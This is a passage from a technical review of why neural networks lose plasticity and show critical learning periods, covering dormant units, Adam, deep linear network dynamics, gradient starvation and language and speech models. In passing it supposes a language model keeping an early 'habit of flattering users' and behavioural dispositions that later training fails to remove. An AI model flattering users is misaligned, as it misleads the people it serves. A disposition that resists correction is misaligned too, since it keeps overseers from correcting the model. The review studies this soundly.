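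Fixing one cause of lost plasticity often left the others in place. Leaky ReLU units can't die, but networks built from them still lost plasticity when their labels kept changing. Normalisation layers did not remove the harm from large targets. Combining these layers with a penalty on large weights worked much better, and accuracy tended to rise over time in classification tests with 20 successive changes of task. The penalty interfered with learning in Atari agents, so Lyle and colleagues used normalisation without it for them and got modest gains. Kastner and colleagues also treat dormant units as one of several causes, along with a falling effective learning rate and outdated gradient records in optimisers such as Adam.

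Resetting dormant units can even reduce accuracy. *Load Balancing Neurons* repeated the ImageNet and CIFAR-100 tests of Dohare and colleagues and measured each unit's firing rate, the share of inputs for which it is on. On ImageNet, ReDo almost eliminated units that were always off, but it left many units on for nearly every input, and accuracy was lower than with the other remedies. On CIFAR-100, 62.3 percent of units were dormant at the end with ReDo, compared with 50.0 percent without it, and accuracy was also lower. Continual backpropagation did well in the CIFAR-100 test, so the results seem to depend heavily on which units are reset and how often.

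The best results came from keeping units between the two extremes. After each batch, the new method shifted each unit's threshold slightly to keep the unit on for about half of the inputs. This gave higher accuracy than continual backpropagation on both series of tasks.

### Language models that learn eight languages in turn

Most of this evidence comes from small networks and artificial tasks. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* tested language models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting token embeddings. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then on the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian. The cycle then repeated with fresh text, up to 48 times.

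After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese. They measured how quickly its errors on unseen Vietnamese text fell, then discarded the copy so Vietnamese remained new to the main model. They reset the optimiser before each language, which rules out outdated gradient records as the cause of any decline.

Earlier training at first helped most of the models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model began to learn it less well, and larger models generally held out longer:

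| Parameters | Blocks of 5 billion tokens before the decline | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 30 billion |
| 12 million | 6 | 30 billion |
| 27 million | 16 | 80 billion |
| 39 million | 18 | 90 billion |
| 53 million | 54 | 270 billion |
| 83 million | 54 | 270 billion |
| 106 million | 62 | 310 billion |
| 314 million | 118 | 590 billion |

To date these turning points more precisely, the researchers added Vietnamese tests within the cycles, but only after Chinese, German and Russian. Some of the other languages helped or hindered Vietnamese enough to hide the small effect they were looking for. They then fitted a power law, in which T is the number of blocks before the decline and P the number of parameters:

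T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, and for one with 7 billion, after about 9 trillion. This roughly matches the results of Springer and colleagues, whose billion-parameter model began to fine-tune less well somewhere beyond 2 trillion tokens, while their 7-billion-parameter model showed no consistent effect. However, the formula was fitted to only eight points, two of which lie some way off the line, and these predictions fall well outside the range of those points. The two studies also measured different things.

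The three smallest models also became worse at learning Vietnamese when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so sudden changes of language were not essential to the decline. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its first result after 475 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 320 billion when it trained on the languages one after another.

Dormant units do not explain the pattern. The 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity of the three models examined closely, but its share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle, while it kept getting worse at learning Vietnamese. The number of dormant units did increase in the models with 53 and 106 million parameters, mostly in a single layer. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95 percent of the units in the eighth layer were dormant by the threshold of 0.01.

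Other measures failed in similar ways. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles, as learning was getting worse. Attention heads that spread their attention almost evenly became more common before learning declined in that model, but only after it declined in the 12-million-parameter model. The researchers do not claim to have found the cause.

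### Why units die and why they stay dead

Units often die just after a sudden change of task. In a 2024 paper, Lyle and colleagues trained a network to memorise random labels for handwritten digits, then reshuffled the labels. While the network was unlearning its confident but now wrong answers, updates tended to push a unit's weighted sum in the same direction for all inputs, and many units died. Some recovered once the network began to learn the new labels.

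Adam can make this worse. It divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, and the second average changes much more slowly. If the gradients suddenly become a hundred times larger and stay that way, Adam's steps with its usual settings are about 6.5 times their normal size after ten updates. In the 2023 study, repeatedly reshuffling the labels killed most of a network's ReLU units in this way. Making the second average respond faster and increasing the constant in the denominator together prevented the collapse.

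Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, found another cause in the inputs themselves. The experiments used Atari agents whose first three layers kept their random starting weights, so that the inputs to the next layer could be measured and altered in advance. More units died when those inputs lay far from zero compared with how much they varied, a ratio that Norton calls the offset:

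offset = (length of the average input vector) / √(total variance of the inputs)

A ReLU unit divides its inputs into those that switch it on and those that don't. If the inputs form a tight cluster far from zero, a random dividing line usually misses the cluster, so the unit is on for all of the inputs or none of them.

In the game Pong, most of the screen is a bright background that hardly changes, which gives the input a large offset. Subtracting the average screen raised the number of live units in the first trained layer from 3–6 to 59–63 out of 64. All the agents trained with this subtraction reached a score of 18, out of a maximum of 21, within 5 million steps, while none of the agents trained on unaltered screens reached it in 50 million.

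Large updates also seem to kill units, though the evidence is weaker. Under Adam, one update can change a unit's weighted input sum by roughly the learning rate times the number of inputs, if the inputs have size 1 and all the weight changes shift the sum in the same direction. At the learning rate used here, that is 0.78 for a unit with 3,136 inputs and 0.016 for one with 64. In the game Breakout, three quarters of the units typically died in the layer with 3,136 inputs per unit, compared with about a quarter in the layer with 64.

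More live units did not always mean better learning. In Breakout, a much smaller learning rate in the first trained layer kept 36 to 46 units alive instead of 9 to 26, but the agents scored lower, perhaps because the smaller rate slowed their learning. In an earlier and much longer run, one Pong agent scored 18.8 with only three live units in that layer. These results come from small networks and mostly single runs, but they show that the number of dead units can be a poor measure of how well a network has learned.

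*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why damaged units do not recover. It proves that gradient descent can't leave certain regions of weight space once it has entered them. In one such region, some units are saturated on every input, so their incoming weights have zero gradient and stay fixed whatever the rest of the network does.

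Another region contains duplicated units. Consider two units that contribute to the same output:

y = a₁φ(w₁x) + a₂φ(w₂x)

The gradient for w₁ is (∂L/∂y) · a₁ · φ′(w₁x) · x, and the gradient for w₂ has the same form. If w₁ = w₂ and a₁ = a₂, both units receive identical updates and remain identical, so they act as a single unit. Changing the data or using Adam doesn't separate them, provided the optimiser starts with the same internal state for both.

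Both traps depend on exact conditions. A ReLU unit that is off for all the old data may respond to new data, as the example with an input of 4 showed. A little randomness can separate duplicates. In small networks, adding noise one percent as large as the gradient to a single update was enough to start separating them, and dropout also worked. But in vision transformers, which apply the attention-based design of language models to images, the duplicates separated only slightly.

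Joudaki and colleagues also argue that ordinary learning leads networks into these traps, because compressing data into a few strong features helps a network generalise but makes its units more alike. When they trained networks on 40 image tasks in sequence, dead or duplicated units became more common as training accuracy fell. This fits the theory but does not show which change came first.

### Difficulty with anything new

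Dormant units make a network worse at learning in general, so they don't obviously explain why it would keep one particular thing it learned early, such as coarse filters from blurred photographs or a habit of flattering users. A language model with too few working units should be slow to learn anything new, including Vietnamese or honesty, whatever it learned first.

The CIFAR-100 experiments of Dohare and colleagues support this distinction. The network lost plasticity, but they found no correlation between when a class was introduced and the network's final accuracy on it. In the Atari agents, removing dormant units did not change performance, so whatever those agents had retained from earlier training was stored in units that were still active.

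Dormancy could still contribute indirectly. If blur killed the units that would otherwise have learned fine detail, the coarse filters might persist because no finer filters competed with them. One test would be to reset dormant units when the sharp images arrive. If dormancy were the obstacle, the network should then recover without a higher learning rate. Achille and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation. Gradients in the lower layers of their impaired networks had not shrunk, though they should have if most units there had died.

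Kleinman and colleagues found critical periods in deep linear networks, where units can't saturate because they have no activation function and their slope is 1 for every input. This is clearer evidence against the dormancy explanation than the critical period that Achille and colleagues found in a ResNet. Units inside a ResNet can still die, as they did on CIFAR-100.

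## Why do networks without nonlinear units get stuck too?

The critical learning periods that Kleinman and colleagues found in deep linear networks come from competition between different ways of reducing the error. Whatever a network learns first reduces its error, and only the remaining error drives further learning, so an alternative that starts late may never develop. The effect is permanent only when the later data allow more than one solution. Otherwise, deep linear networks almost always recover, though sometimes slowly.

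### Why learning follows an S-shaped curve

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another. With two layers,

y = W₂W₁x

The two matrices multiply to a single matrix, so the network can compute only what a one-layer network can. But it learns differently, because the effect of a weight in one layer depends on the weights in the other. Theorists like these networks because they learn in some of the same ways as ordinary networks but have solvable equations.

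Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved them by splitting a task into independent parts. They assumed whitened inputs, meaning inputs rescaled to be uncorrelated and equally variable. Everything the network can learn is then in the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs, which one can always write as a sum:

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

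Each term is a singular mode, which links a pattern v in the inputs to a pattern u in the outputs. Its singular value s is the strength of the link. In a dataset about living things, a strong mode might separate plants from animals, and a weaker one might separate fish from birds.

For a single mode, let a be the strength of the weights from the input pattern to the hidden layer, and b the strength of the weights from there to the output pattern. The network's version of the mode has strength ab, and the loss is ½(s − ab)². Gradient descent with very small steps gives

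da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

where time t is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. If a and b start out equal, their product k = ab follows

dk/dt = 2k(s − k)

The factor k makes learning slow at the start, when the weights are small, and the factor s − k makes it slow at the end, when little error is left. Learning is fast in between, so k traces an S-shaped curve. In a one-layer network the equation is dk/dt = s − k, without the factor k, so learning begins at full speed.

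Solving the two-layer equation gives the time needed to get from a starting strength k₀ to a strength k:

t = (1/2s) · ln[ k(s − k₀) / (k₀(s − k)) ]

| Strength s of the mode | Time to half strength from k₀ = 0.001 | Time to half strength from k₀ = 0.000001 | Time from 10 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 6.91 | 2.20 |

Strong modes come first. A smaller start lengthens the wait before a mode appears but doesn't change how long the rise takes.

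Saxe and colleagues compared these curves with simulations on 32 inputs, each linked to 1,000 output features arranged in a branching hierarchy. A linear network that started from small random weights followed the curves reasonably well, and so did a network with tanh units. They warn that the tanh network's match probably depends on the task. Tanh units are almost linear while their inputs are small, so the theory should become less accurate as the weights grow.

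### Waiting at saddle points

A saddle point is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, as the ground does at a mountain pass. In the one-mode network, a = b = 0 is a saddle point. Each weight's gradient has the other weight as a factor, so both gradients are zero there. The loss falls if the two weights move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they move away with opposite signs.

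A network with small initial weights starts near this point and stays there for a while. Then its strongest mode grows quickly, and the network arrives near a second saddle point, where it has learned only that mode. After another delay, it learns the next mode, and so on. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) proved in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* that a network starting from very small random weights moves from the first saddle point to the second. This is certain for networks with up to three layers, but for deeper ones they could guarantee only a probability of at least one half. They conjectured that the later steps follow the same pattern. In one experiment, a four-layer network was trained to reconstruct a matrix made of three modes, and its loss plateaued three times.

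The length of the first wait depends on depth. If α is the scale of the initial weights, the escape time is proportional to log(1/α) for a two-layer network and to 1/α^(L−2) for a network with L > 2 layers. Making the initial weights a thousand times smaller adds a fixed amount to the wait with two layers, but makes it a thousand times longer with three layers and a million times longer with four.

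*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) proves the whole sequence for two-layer networks, building on special cases that others worked out since 2019. Let ρ be the scale of the squared initial weights. As ρ approaches zero, a network that has trained for a time c · log(1/ρ) has fully learned every mode stronger than 1/(2c) and nothing of the weaker ones. A mode of strength s therefore appears at time log(1/ρ)/(2s). The network stays near each saddle point for a time of order log(1/ρ), then moves to the next in a time that does not grow as ρ shrinks. The proof assumes whitened inputs, one layer that starts at exactly zero, and another that starts as a random set of perpendicular directions.

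In a large network with many modes of similar strength, the separate steps merge into a smooth decline in the loss, so the absence of plateaus doesn't rule out one-at-a-time learning. The network's weights also turn towards the input and output patterns of the task before the loss moves, an effect Martin and colleagues call silent alignment. A flat loss early in training is therefore poor evidence that the first data had no effect.

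Saddle points explain why training stalls better than they explain why it would stay stuck. According to Saxe and colleagues, the loss of a linear network has no poor local minima, so a network that pauses at a saddle point normally escapes eventually. The saddle-to-saddle account does predict which modes a network will have learned by a given time, and so which ones a deficit can still affect.

### Two pathways compete for one mode

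Kleinman and colleagues' first model represents two eyes as two separate chains of layers, a and b, which receive the same input and add their outputs together. To imitate covering an eye, the researchers stopped updating chain b for a while and then resumed.

The equation for a single mode takes a few lines. Suppose each pathway has D layers and all its weights for this mode equal w, so that its contribution is k = w^D. Gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight at the rate

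dw/dt = w^(D−1) · (s − k_a − k_b)

and since dk/dt = D · w^(D−1) · dw/dt, the contribution of either pathway follows

dk/dt = D · k^(2−2/D) · (s − k_a − k_b)

The last factor is the remaining error, which both pathways share, so progress by one pathway reduces the error that drives the other.

Take a mode of strength 10, and let both pathways start at 0.01. Without any interference they end up with 5 each. Now block pathway b until a reaches 1, when the network has learned only a tenth of the mode, and then let both pathways learn until the error is gone:

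| Depth D | Final contribution of a | Final contribution of b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 9.99 | 0.01 |

At depth 1, the factor k^(2−2/D) equals 1, so both pathways grow at the same speed after the block and the gap between them stays at 0.99. At depth 2, growth is proportional to size, so pathway a, which is 100 times as large as b when the block ends, stays 100 times as large. At depth 3, growth increases more than proportionally with size, and the ratio widens to about 700 to 1.

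A late block has almost no effect. If each pathway has already reached 4.9 when the block begins, only 0.2 of the mode is left to learn, so even if pathway a learns all of it, the result is 5.1 to 4.9. Blocking both pathways together does no harm either, because it only pauses training. In animals, covering one eye early in life likewise does more damage than covering both.

In every row of the table, the two contributions add up to 10, so the network's overall output recovers completely. Only the split between the pathways stays fixed. Judged by final performance, the usual measure, this network has no critical learning period. The damage shows up when one tests pathway b alone, as one would test a kitten's formerly covered eye.

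Further training can't correct the split, because the error is zero and neither pathway gets any gradient. Pathway b can still learn, however, so this is very different from a general loss of plasticity. If someone removed pathway a from the depth-2 network, the error would return and b would take over the whole mode. It would reach half strength in about two thirds of the time it would have needed from its original starting point.

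Kleinman and colleagues confirmed the pattern in full simulations, with four layers per pathway and a constant learning rate. They blocked pathway b for 150 epochs. When the block started at the beginning of training, pathway a learned every mode. When it started at epoch 400, pathway b kept its half of the strong modes but did not learn the four weakest, which neither pathway had learned before the block. A block starting at epoch 750 had a negligible effect. On this account, each mode has its own window, which closes when the network has learned that mode, rather than one window closing for the whole network.

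Another simulation blocked pathway b for the first 200 epochs and permanently disabled one mode in pathway a. Pathway b then learned only that mode. Similarly, when researchers in a 1972 animal experiment damaged a small area of the open eye's retina, the covered eye later took over just that part of the visual field.

Unequal starting weights can also create a head start, just as a block can. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) describes pathways as racing to fit the data, and attributes specialisation to this inequality, which lets one pathway finish before the other begins. In the equation above, starting values of 0.02 and 0.01 lead to a split of about 6.7 to 3.3 at depth 2 and 9.7 to 0.3 at depth 3.

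### Large steps can even out the split

The fixed split depends on small steps. The equations above describe gradient descent in the limit of small steps, where a network stops moving once it reaches zero error. With larger steps, it stays there only if the sharpness at that point is below the stability limit, 2/η.

When the error is zero, the sharpness for one mode is

D · k_a^(2−2/D) + D · k_b^(2−2/D)

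At depth 3, the sharpness is about 65 for the lopsided split and about 51 for the even one, so a learning rate between roughly 0.031 and 0.039 makes the lopsided split unstable and leaves the even one stable. At depth 2, both splits have a sharpness of 20, so no learning rate makes only the lopsided one unstable.

*Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds that large steps re-balance the pathways in the strongest modes but leave the weaker modes unchanged. Greater depth allows more modes to re-balance, even though it also makes the original split more extreme. Sharpness peaks early, while the dominant pathway is still forming, and a step that is too large at that point can flip the sign of the pathway's contribution. Starting with small steps and increasing them later avoids this.

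Pawlak's learning rate restarts, which repaired most of the damage from blur, may have worked partly through this mechanism, although he did not test this. Weight decay would not help, because it penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is the same for every split at depth 2 and smaller for the lopsided split at depth 3.

### When the first task spoils the second

Kleinman and colleagues' second model does perform worse at the end of training. Its task is matrix completion, filling in the missing entries of a table, such as the ratings viewers would give to films they haven't seen. This is possible only if the table has a simple structure. The usual measure of simplicity is rank, the number of independent patterns one must mix to produce every row.

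The researchers generated 100 × 100 tables and revealed 2,000 of the 10,000 entries. They trained a network that was a product of weight matrices, W = W_D ⋯ W₁, to match the revealed entries and tested it on the hidden ones. Starting from small weights, such a network adds one mode at a time and tends to stop at a low rank. For a table of rank 5, the average squared error was 0.0001 with three layers, 0.053 with two and 0.795 with one.

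They then trained networks on a table of rank 10 before switching to the table of rank 5, with the same positions revealed. If they switched by epoch 10,000, before the network had learned many modes of the first table, it still found a low-rank solution and filled in the hidden entries well. If they switched later, the network kept extra modes and did worse on the hidden entries, even after 30,000 further epochs at a constant learning rate. The effect was larger in three-layer networks than in two-layer ones. One-layer networks showed no effect, but only because they never learn anything about hidden entries.

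The direction of the change in rank mattered. Training first on a table of rank 2 or rank 5 did no harm. A first table of rank 10 also did no harm when the researchers revealed 3,000 or 4,000 entries. With 4,000, the network eventually lost the extra modes and ended with exactly five, however long it had trained on the first table.

Counting free parameters roughly explains why. A 100-by-100 table of rank r has r(200 − r) free parameters, which is 975 for rank 5 and 1,900 for rank 10. A network left with ten large modes therefore has almost enough to fit arbitrary values in 2,000 entries. It can fit the new data by adjusting those modes, and once it does, the loss doesn't penalize it for keeping all ten. With 3,000 entries, ten modes are too few to fit arbitrary values.

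In a related test, networks trained first on 1,000 revealed entries of a table, then on 1,500 entries of the same table, including the original 1,000. After a long enough first stage, the deeper networks ended with larger errors on the hidden entries than networks trained on all 1,500 from the start. The harm again disappeared when the final dataset was large. This is a linear version of the warm-starting problem that Ash and Adams found in image networks. It also fits Pawlak's finding that starting on 1,000 clean photographs was worse than starting on blurred ones.

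In both of these models, early learning determines which explanation the network settles on when the later data fit several equally well. When the later data do determine the answer, early learning should not affect what a linear network computes. For example, in *From Lazy to Rich*, Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer linear networks on a series of tasks with whitened inputs, so each task had a single best solution. After the network has fully learned a new task, its loss on an old one depends only on how similar the two tasks are.

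This also suggests looking for entrenchment where training doesn't favour one solution over another. For example, Shinnick and colleagues found a lasting effect in small language models that appeared only after fine-tuning, not in how well the models predicted text. If two internal solutions predict ordinary text equally well, training on that text does little to move a model from one to the other. The same reasoning would apply to a behavioural disposition that later training neither rewards nor contradicts.

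More data can also change which solution a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the length of a rule and the length of the list of exceptions it leaves. With few examples, a crude shortcut and its exceptions are shorter in total than a more complex rule. As examples accumulate, the list of exceptions grows until the complex rule gives the shorter total. On the paper's partly artificial image benchmark, networks moved from shortcuts to complex features in the predicted order. In matrix completion, extra data instead led to a simpler solution. In both cases, the network changed its solution when there was enough evidence against the old one.

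### Gradient starvation

Ordinary nonlinear networks have a similar problem, called gradient starvation. In a classifier, the gradient from an example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct answer. Suppose one feature alone raises the logit for the correct answer from 0 to 5. Then 1 − p falls from 0.5 to 0.0067, and any other feature in that example gets a gradient about 75 times smaller than at the start.

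The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which considers a class whose examples all contain one feature while only some contain a second. Either feature identifies the class perfectly, but the network fails to classify an example with confidence if it contains only the second, because learning the more common feature leaves too little gradient to learn the other. In a test on images with an artificial "light" feature, the trained network relied on that feature alone.

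*Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows that a small change in the data can cause this. A two-layer network with 500 ReLU units learned to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both coordinates. After a slight shift of the points made a straight line sufficient, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, normalisation layers, Adam and a different architecture did not change this.

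Networks trained on real images can neglect features in the same way. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits an experiment from 2020 in which each input joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The networks in the original experiment relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their answers. Larger networks and combinations of several networks behaved the same way. However, the 2026 paper finds that networks do attend to the photographs if the strongest directions in their weights are counted as learned features. A network may therefore have learned a feature even when its answers don't appear to depend on it.

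As in the linear case, starvation lasts only while the dominant feature is enough to predict the answer on the training data. An example that has the neglected feature but not the dominant one, or in which the two conflict, produces a large error and restores the gradient. The unsuccessful remedies in *Gradient Starvation* changed how the network trained, but both features still predicted the answer equally well.

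Competition between features would explain several results of the blur experiment. Blur gives coarse filters a head start. When training switches to sharp images, the network may be able to fit them with those filters and some memorisation, which leaves little error to drive the growth of finer filters. Random noise gives no useful filter a head start, and networks that began with noise ended up better than those that began with blur. Starting with upside-down photographs did no lasting harm, and they favour largely the same edge detectors as upright ones. Competition would also explain why deeper image networks suffered more damage.

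This is still a conjecture about image networks, but it leads to a testable prediction. If two networks train on blurred images for the same period, the one that then trains on a much larger set of sharp photographs should suffer less lasting damage, even if both have the same number of updates and the same learning rate schedule. Explanations based on small steps or dormant units do not obviously predict this.

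### When the target changes sign

Earlier learning can also speed up later learning. Saxe and colleagues trained a five-layer linear network to reproduce pictures of handwritten digits before training it to classify them. It learned to classify faster than a network that started from small random weights, even counting the time spent on the first task. The first task had already strengthened the network's response to the input patterns needed for the second, so the network avoided the delay at the saddle point near zero.

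The least helpful kind of earlier learning has the right patterns with the wrong sign. This is reversal learning, which psychologists study by teaching an animal that one of two options brings a reward and then swapping them. Suppose the one-mode network has learned a target of 10 with a = b = 3.16, and the target changes to −10. The equations become

da/dt = b(−10 − ab) and db/dt = a(−10 − ab)

Because a and b are equal, they shrink together and stall at the saddle point at zero, halfway to the new answer, as the weights of the two-weight classifier did after its label flipped.

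If the two weights differ, the network gets through. Both a² and b² change at the same rate, 2ab(s − ab), so the difference a² − b² stays constant throughout training. When the smaller weight reaches zero, the larger one is still some distance from it and pushes the smaller one on to the other side. For a small difference d = a² − b², the time the output needs to get from 10 to −5 is approximately

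t = (1/20) · ln(800/d²)

Reversal takes 1.0 units of time for a difference of 0.001 and 1.7 for a difference of 0.000001. Learning from scratch, from a starting strength of 0.001 to a strength of 5 with a target of 10, takes 0.46. Reversal is slower than fresh learning here, but it still succeeds.

Dominé, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, derived exact solutions for how two-layer linear networks learn when they start with knowledge from an earlier task. *From Lazy to Rich* later applied such solutions to reversal, where the network must learn the reverse of the earlier task. In theory, a network with perfectly balanced layers stays stuck at a saddle point and never learns the reversed task. In simulations, rounding errors eventually push it off the saddle point, but only after a very long delay. A network with any imbalance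 between its layers learns the reversed task.

Networks that learn from small initial weights stay nearly balanced, because the difference between their layers starts out tiny and never changes. Small initial weights, which make a network learn one mode at a time, therefore also slow a later reversal. When Dominé and colleagues changed the balance between the layers after a first task, more unbalanced networks learned new tasks faster and better, including a reversed one.

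Reversal learning thus mostly involves slow relearning rather than permanent damage, because real training rarely balances the layers perfectly and the noise from random batches would move a network off the saddle point. Reversal learning also differs from the two pathways and from matrix completion in that the new data directly contradict the old answer.

### Where the linear theory stops

The saddle-to-saddle account depends on small initial weights. Jacot and colleagues show that a very wide linear network with larger initial weights starts close to a solution and far from any saddle point. It then learns quickly, without plateaus, but no longer tends toward simple solutions. When they trained networks to complete a rank-1 table from 20 percent of its entries, those with small initial weights came close to zero error on the hidden entries, while those with large ones did no better than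 predicting zero for every entry. Across the small initial weights that Kleinman and colleagues tried, the critical period changed but never disappeared. With smaller weights, the first task took longer to do any harm, but the eventual harm was greater.

An imbalance between layers can have an effect similar to that of large weights. Dominé and colleagues found that a strongly unbalanced two-layer network learns all its modes at about the same rate, along an exponential curve instead of an S-shaped one.

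The optimiser also affects whether a network learns features one at a time. Muon, a recent method for training large models, gives every direction in a weight matrix an update of about the same size, so the network no longer learns strong modes faster than weak ones. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, show that Muon learns features in parallel when each update uses the whole dataset. With small random batches, it learns them one after another, because when the noise in a batch is large compared with the gradient, Muon's average update becomes roughly proportional to the gradient, as in ordinary gradient descent. A modern model, even a linear one, therefore may not learn features one at a time.

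The data in these models are also much simpler than photographs or text. Most of the exact solutions assume whitened inputs, and all the networks compute linear functions of their inputs. Kleinman and colleagues found that blocking a pathway had similar effects in networks with tanh and ReLU units. This supports the idea that competition matters in nonlinear networks, but these networks were small too.

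A more basic limit is that, in the exact solutions for linear networks, each mode grows independently of the others, so a network could learn to tell fish from birds without first learning to tell plants from animals. In an image network, by contrast, shape detectors take their input from edge detectors, and linear theory has no counterpart to this dependence.

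## Does early learning persist because later learning is built on it?

In a deep network, later learning usually builds on earlier learning. According to the dependence explanation, a low-level feature persists because changing it would disturb everything the network computes from it. According to the capacity explanation, early data take up units that a small network later needs for something else. Speech recognisers keep a useful trace of a lost language in their lowest layers, but nobody has shown that dependence preserves it. Early data can do lasting harm to small image networks that does not occur in wider ones, but there is only weak evidence that this extends to language models.

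### Why a shared feature is hard to move

Suppose a low-level unit outputs wx, and n higher units read this output, each multiplying it by its own weight aᵢ. If reader i should produce the value tᵢ, the loss is

L = ½ Σ (tᵢ − aᵢwx)²

Let x, w, all the aᵢ and all the targets equal 1, so that the loss is zero. Changing w by 0.1 then raises the loss by 0.005 if there is one reader and by 0.5 if there are a hundred. Changing a single reader's weight by 0.1 raises it by 0.005 in either case.

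However, having many readers doesn't always slow changes to w, because the gradient for w is the sum of the contributions from all of them. If new data raise all hundred targets to 2, w moves much faster than any reader's weight. If new data raise half the targets to 2 and lower the rest to 0, the contributions to w cancel at first, and more of the change happens in the readers' weights. Under gradient descent with small steps, w ends at 1.97 in the first case but only 1.41 in the second. A shared feature should therefore change least when later tasks push it in conflicting directions or can use it as it is.

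The loss depends only on the current training data, so once German speech is removed, changing the features used for German no longer raises the loss, unless French uses them too.

Evolutionary biologists describe a similar effect in proteins. *Historical contingency and entrenchment in protein evolution under purifying selection* (2014) reports that most mutations made little difference when they became established, but reversing them after later mutations had accumulated was typically very harmful. If networks behave the same way, early learning should become harder to undo as later learning builds on it.

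### Speech recognisers that lose a language

Plantinga and colleagues propose later learning's dependence on earlier learning as a cause of critical periods in both people and networks. Their speech-recognition networks had 109 million parameters and trained on about 1,000 hours of speech per language. In the main experiment, training switched from German to French after 8,400 updates, when the networks still got about 14 percent of German words wrong. After the switch, the networks lost their ability to recognise German but matched French-only networks on French.

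To look for traces of German, the researchers ran 500 German recordings through each network and measured which recordings produced activity similar to one another's in each layer. They compared these patterns between networks. In layers 1 to 4, the German-to-French networks resembled German-trained networks more than French-only networks did, and this extra resemblance stopped fading after about 15,000 updates on French. Layers 5 to 12 showed almost no extra resemblance.

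Networks that started with English served as a control because English is related to German. Their extra resemblance to German-trained networks was 6.3 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for networks that started with German, and the margins of error overlapped. Much of the trace may therefore consist of features that suit both languages.

Relearning gave a clearer result. Networks trained on German and then French showed a saving of about 14 percent over French-only networks, and 12.8 percent over networks trained on English and then French. Starting with English therefore saved less than 2 percent, and nearly all of the saving came from having learned German.

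### What the layer swap shows

To locate the source of this saving, Plantinga and colleagues exchanged blocks of layers between German-to-French and French-only networks:

1. Swap the same block in both directions, which produces two hybrid networks.
2. Train the hybrids on French for 2,000 updates, changing only the parts that connect the swapped block to the rest.
3. Train both hybrids on German and compare how fast they learn.

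Both hybrids go through the same surgery, so any general damage from it should largely cancel out in the comparison.

Swapping layers 1 to 4 left the smallest difference in learning speed. According to the paper's abstract, the advantage disappeared, but according to the fuller account, the swap removed only a significant fraction of it. Other layers probably contribute too. If the lowest layers carried the whole advantage, swapping them should have reversed it, because the French-only network would have received the layers that speed up learning German.

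The swap is good evidence that the lowest layers help cause faster relearning, but it doesn't explain why their traces of German survived. German sound features may have suited French well enough to produce little error for training to correct. Lower layers may also change slowly for reasons other than later layers' dependence on them. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) found that later layers changed faster than earlier ones in image networks that learned a series of tasks. This pattern fits dependence, but it also fits the simpler idea that early layers hold features most tasks can share.

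One result fits the dependence explanation poorly. If that explanation is right, longer training on a first language such as German should build more on the lowest layers and so leave a stronger trace. On average across four pairs of languages, the trace peaked after 5,000 to 6,700 updates on the first language and had begun to weaken by 8,400. The trace kept getting stronger with longer training only in the English-to-French networks.

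### When the lowest level changes most

Benymon and colleagues' small text model showed the reverse pattern. After training switched from English to German or Finnish, the model's two main layers still represented English sentences much as before, with similarities between 0.76 and 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical direction. In the embedding layer below them, similarity fell to nearly zero in the first epoch and slightly below zero in the second.

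An embedding layer is a table that gives each word piece its own list of numbers. Each entry is used only when its word piece occurs, while an edge detector is used on almost every image. This may explain the difference, since dependence protects features that many computations use, whichever layer they are in, but one small model is weak evidence either way.

Text models also lack the sound-processing layers where the German trace survived. This may help reconcile the results of Plantinga and colleagues with those of Constantinescu and colleagues, who found no critical period in text models and saw them lose much of their first language. *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025) also found that text models became much worse at predicting their first language after an abrupt switch. But the speech recognisers lost their first language just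 as completely in their output, despite the surviving trace, so these results leave open whether text models keep a hidden trace too.

Some speech models recover less fully than those of Plantinga and colleagues. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) studied models that learn from audio without transcripts. After equal training on a second language, models first trained on another language did worse on the second than models trained only on the second. But more training on the first language narrowed this gap, whereas a critical period would widen it.

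### Later learning can reuse directions of change

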